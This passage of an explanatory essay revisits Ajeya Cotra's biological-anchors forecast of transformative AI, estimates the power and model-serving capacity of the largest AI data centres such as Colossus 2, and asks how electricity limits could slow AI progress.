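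To get a date, Cotra then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her median as 2090 under more conservative assumptions and 2040 under more aggressive ones.

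### Where the forecast went wrong

The median of 2052 now looks about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, needing less computing for the same result. Later data from the research organisation Epoch AI put the figure at 200%, a tripling every year.

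Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about five, while tripling each year multiplies it by 729. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because a transformative task has no simple benchmark for researchers to optimise. But researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old system, and progress at the frontier was much faster. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. An early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, had pointed out that she spent little time forecasting prices, algorithms and spending compared with the time she spent on the training requirement.

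A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Effective computing is the amount of computing available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions made it grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's data imply 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, so with constant growth

years to wait = 12 ÷ log10(annual growth)

This gives 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, so counting from 2020, AI would arrive in 2042 or 2032. More detailed models give similar answers. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research alone would be transformative enough.

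Other critics objected to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, didn't trust the biological comparisons and expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. He added that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. In Alexander's judgement, no such break had occurred by 2026, but Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to its assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also noticed that the evidence on algorithms was weak. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for growth rates instead of ranges.

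Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work more modestly in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that it shows roughly how late AI could plausibly arrive, without identifying the year. Her figures fit that reading better, since her most and least demanding estimates differ by a factor of 10^14.

The brain estimate matters less than its prominence suggests. A tenfold error in F multiplies the training requirement by 100, which adds about two years at Epoch's growth rate. Some newer forecasts don't start from the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates the computing required for an automated programmer from the length of the tasks that existing systems can complete.

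The 2030 date is only a forecast. It depends on growth in computing, and companies will have to supply the electricity for that growth.

### The power of the largest AI sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites above 800 megawatts as of November 2026. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site is the largest at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover the computing equipment but not the additional power needed for cooling and power conversion. Epoch estimates them from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, as described in its *Methodology*.

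Company announcements can exceed such estimates. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was operating at one gigawatt and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). Epoch's figure ten months later was below one gigawatt. That figure leaves out the cooling equipment, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

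A site of this size could supply some brain simulations easily and others not at all.

| Simulation of a human brain | Power for real time | What 946 MW could run |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, at the Graphcore efficiency with communication | 28 to 42 MW | 22 to 33 brains in real time |
| Point neurons, at the efficiency of Fudan's run | 364 MW | 2 brains in real time |
| Branching neurons, cortex only, current hardware | 0.4 to 1.2 TW | One cortex, 420 to 1,270 times slower than real time |
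| Metabolome, by the 2008 roadmap | 167 TW | One brain, about 177,000 times slower than real time |

These comparisons cover only power. Colossus 2's chips were designed for AI and might not have enough memory or the right connections for a brain simulation. Still, simulating a whole human brain with point neurons would take less electricity than companies already use for AI.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Power does not have to grow as fast, because newer chips do more work per watt. If their efficiency doubles every 2.9 years, the power of the largest site has to double about every nine months to sustain this growth. With the faster doubling time of 1.57 years, it has to double every eleven months.

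### How many copies of a model one site can run

By early November 2026, Colossus 2 had the computing capacity of about 1.11 million H100 chips, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), which cites Epoch. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch counts one H100 as 1,979 teraflops with 8-bit numbers. The site's peak speed is therefore

1.11 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

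AI companies rarely publish how much computation their models need. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra suggests perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long) for a leading model. At that rate, the site could process 5.5 billion tokens per second at peak speed.

It would not reach that speed when writing text. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips often wait for its parameters to arrive from memory. If they achieve 10% of their peak, the site produces 550 million tokens per second. A copy that writes ten tokens per second is at least as fast as a person speaking, so the site could run about 55 million copies. Each would use

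946 MW ÷ 55 million = 17 watts

This is close to the brain's 20 watts, but the match is a coincidence. Each copy would use 170 watts at 1% of peak speed, and a copy that writes 100 tokens per second would use ten times as much power as one that writes 10.

Limited memory could also reduce the number of copies. At 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, the site has about 89 petabytes of memory, or 1.6 gigabytes per copy. A copy working through a long document may need several times that. The number is this high only because many copies share one set of parameters, so a chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for many conversations. Emulations of different people couldn't share synapses this way, since each brain has its own.

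The same assumptions give 1.7 joules per token. A 500-token answer would take about 860 joules, or 0.24 watt-hours. A person typing the same text at one word per second would need about six minutes, and their brain alone would use 7,500 joules in that time. But a model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about as much energy as a brain does in 2.4 hours. Counting operations greatly underestimated the energy needed for brain simulations. It should work better for language models, which mostly multiply large blocks of numbers, but the result still depends on the assumed 10%.

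Training does not match the brain in this way. Moravec imagined that the computers used for training would be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones that run the finished system. Colossus 2's peak speed is about 550 million times the computing speed that one of these copies uses.

### Does broad ability require the brain's computation?

Current AI systems test Stiefel and Coggan's premise that equal intelligence needs equal computation, although they do not settle it.

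At ten tokens per second, a leading model performs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is 1/250 of the 10^15 that Cotra assumes for a brain and a hundred-billionth of the 4 × 10^23 needed to simulate one at the Blue Brain model's level of detail. Planned Obsolescence reports that by August 2026, several such models had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics.

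Cotra also compares a model's learning with a child's. Anthropic's Fable model finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she considers not very different from a typical ten-year-old's time. In 50 hours, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 1.8 × 10^20 operations. A model writing 50 tokens per second would perform 3.6 × 10^18, a fiftieth as many, excluding the computation needed to read the screen. The model may also have read about the game in training, so comparing it with a child who has never played favors the model.

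These results may mean that a system can perform well on a wide range of mental tasks without simulating neurons or matching the brain's computation. Sandberg made a similar argument from speech recognition, but research-level mathematics is a much harder test.

Sceptics can repeat Stiefel and Coggan's objection that such domains are limited, and add that the missing abilities are the ones that require the brain's full computation. AI still can't do many things. Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests by the end of 2026, but in August she found no clear case of it. She thought organising a wedding was far beyond current systems because of their poor reliability and judgement. In the strategy game Slay the Spire 2, agents with software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 two levels higher. Several people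 also doubted that AI agents could explain their own proofs well enough to write the paper.

These gaps are real, but they only weakly support the premise. Organising a party doesn't obviously take more computation than proving a theorem, and people who can organise a party but can't prove a theorem don't lack the neurons to prove one. Better training, longer memory or more practice might close the gaps without matching the brain's computation. Some abilities could still require equal computation, but nobody has shown which ones, so a power estimate based on the premise can't rule out AI that does most of what people do.

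The sceptics have a better argument about training. Running all of Colossus 2 for half a year, at an assumed 40% of peak speed, would provide about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 14,000 times Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. Current systems may need less computation than a brain to do a task, but training them to do it takes far more computation than a brain uses to learn it.

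### How power could slow AI down

Electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. Infobae cites an Epoch estimate of about $44 billion for Colossus 2, or $8.8 billion a year over five years. Running 946 megawatts all year would cost about $660 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that price would raise the total annual cost by only 7%.

Getting enough electricity to one place on time is much harder. The Memphis grid could not supply Colossus 2, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. xAI, which built the site and now operates as SpaceXAI, bought a mothballed power station across the state line in Mississippi, ordered another plant from abroad because American suppliers had too little capacity, and installed batteries to smooth peaks in demand. Infobae reports that the company used as many as 35 gas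 turbines with more than 400 megawatts of capacity. It lacked permits to run that many in Tennessee, so it moved some of the equipment to Mississippi, where environmental rules are looser.

On-site generation lets a company start before the grid is ready, but it brings pollution and legal disputes. SpaceX's next site may repeat this pattern at a larger scale. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) describes a proposed Arizona campus that would draw up to six gigawatts. SpaceX expects to need $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and gas turbines may supply the site in the meantime. The state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote on the project. At Colossus 2's cost per watt, a six-gigawatt data centre would cost around $280 billion. The grid upgrades would add little more than 1% to that, so the delay could matter more to the company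 than the money.

Public opposition adds to the uncertainty. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12% by 2028.

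OpenAI's Stargate programme had planned about seven gigawatts of its ten-gigawatt target, according to Quartz (2026). If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every nine to eleven months, it would reach six gigawatts between late 2028 and early 2029. It would reach 120 gigawatts, a tenth of American generating capacity in 2022, between late 2031 and early 2033. A single site that large seems very unlikely, so the growth rate of the past two years probably can't continue much beyond 2030. Companies could divide a training run among several sites, but the total demand for electricity would be the same.

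A power shortage would delay a training run less than the size of the shortage suggests. Even if companies could get no additional power from now on, chip efficiency would still improve by about 27% a year if it doubles every 2.9 years, and algorithms would improve threefold a year if past progress continued. Effective computing would then grow 3.8-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, so gains that would have taken four years would take about seven. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms, and a shortage would slow that work.

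Better algorithms can make up for limited power. Cotra's lower estimate for neural networks is 10^31 FLOP with the methods of 2020, which would take Colossus 2 about 360 years at 40% of its peak speed. If algorithms have since become 729 times as efficient, the same training would take six months. One existing site would then have enough power to train transformative AI if the requirement is near her lower estimate, but her higher estimates would still be out of reach.

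Whether advanced AI is possible at all depends even less on the power supply. A shortage can delay a ten-gigawatt training run, but it doesn't make the run physically impossible. To show that advanced AI is impossible, someone would have to show that every way of building it needs more power than anyone could supply. The terawatt estimates for detailed brain simulation show this for only one approach, at a particular level of detail and speed.

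The number of copies depends on power much more directly. With the same chips and model, half the electricity runs half as many copies. Companies had bought the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. At the efficiency assumed for Colossus 2, these chips would use 17 gigawatts and could run about a billion copies at ten tokens per second each. Older chips would need more power. If each copy had to write 100 tokens per second to do useful work, the same electricity would support 100 million copies. A power shortage could therefore barely delay the first advanced systems but sharply limit how much work they do.
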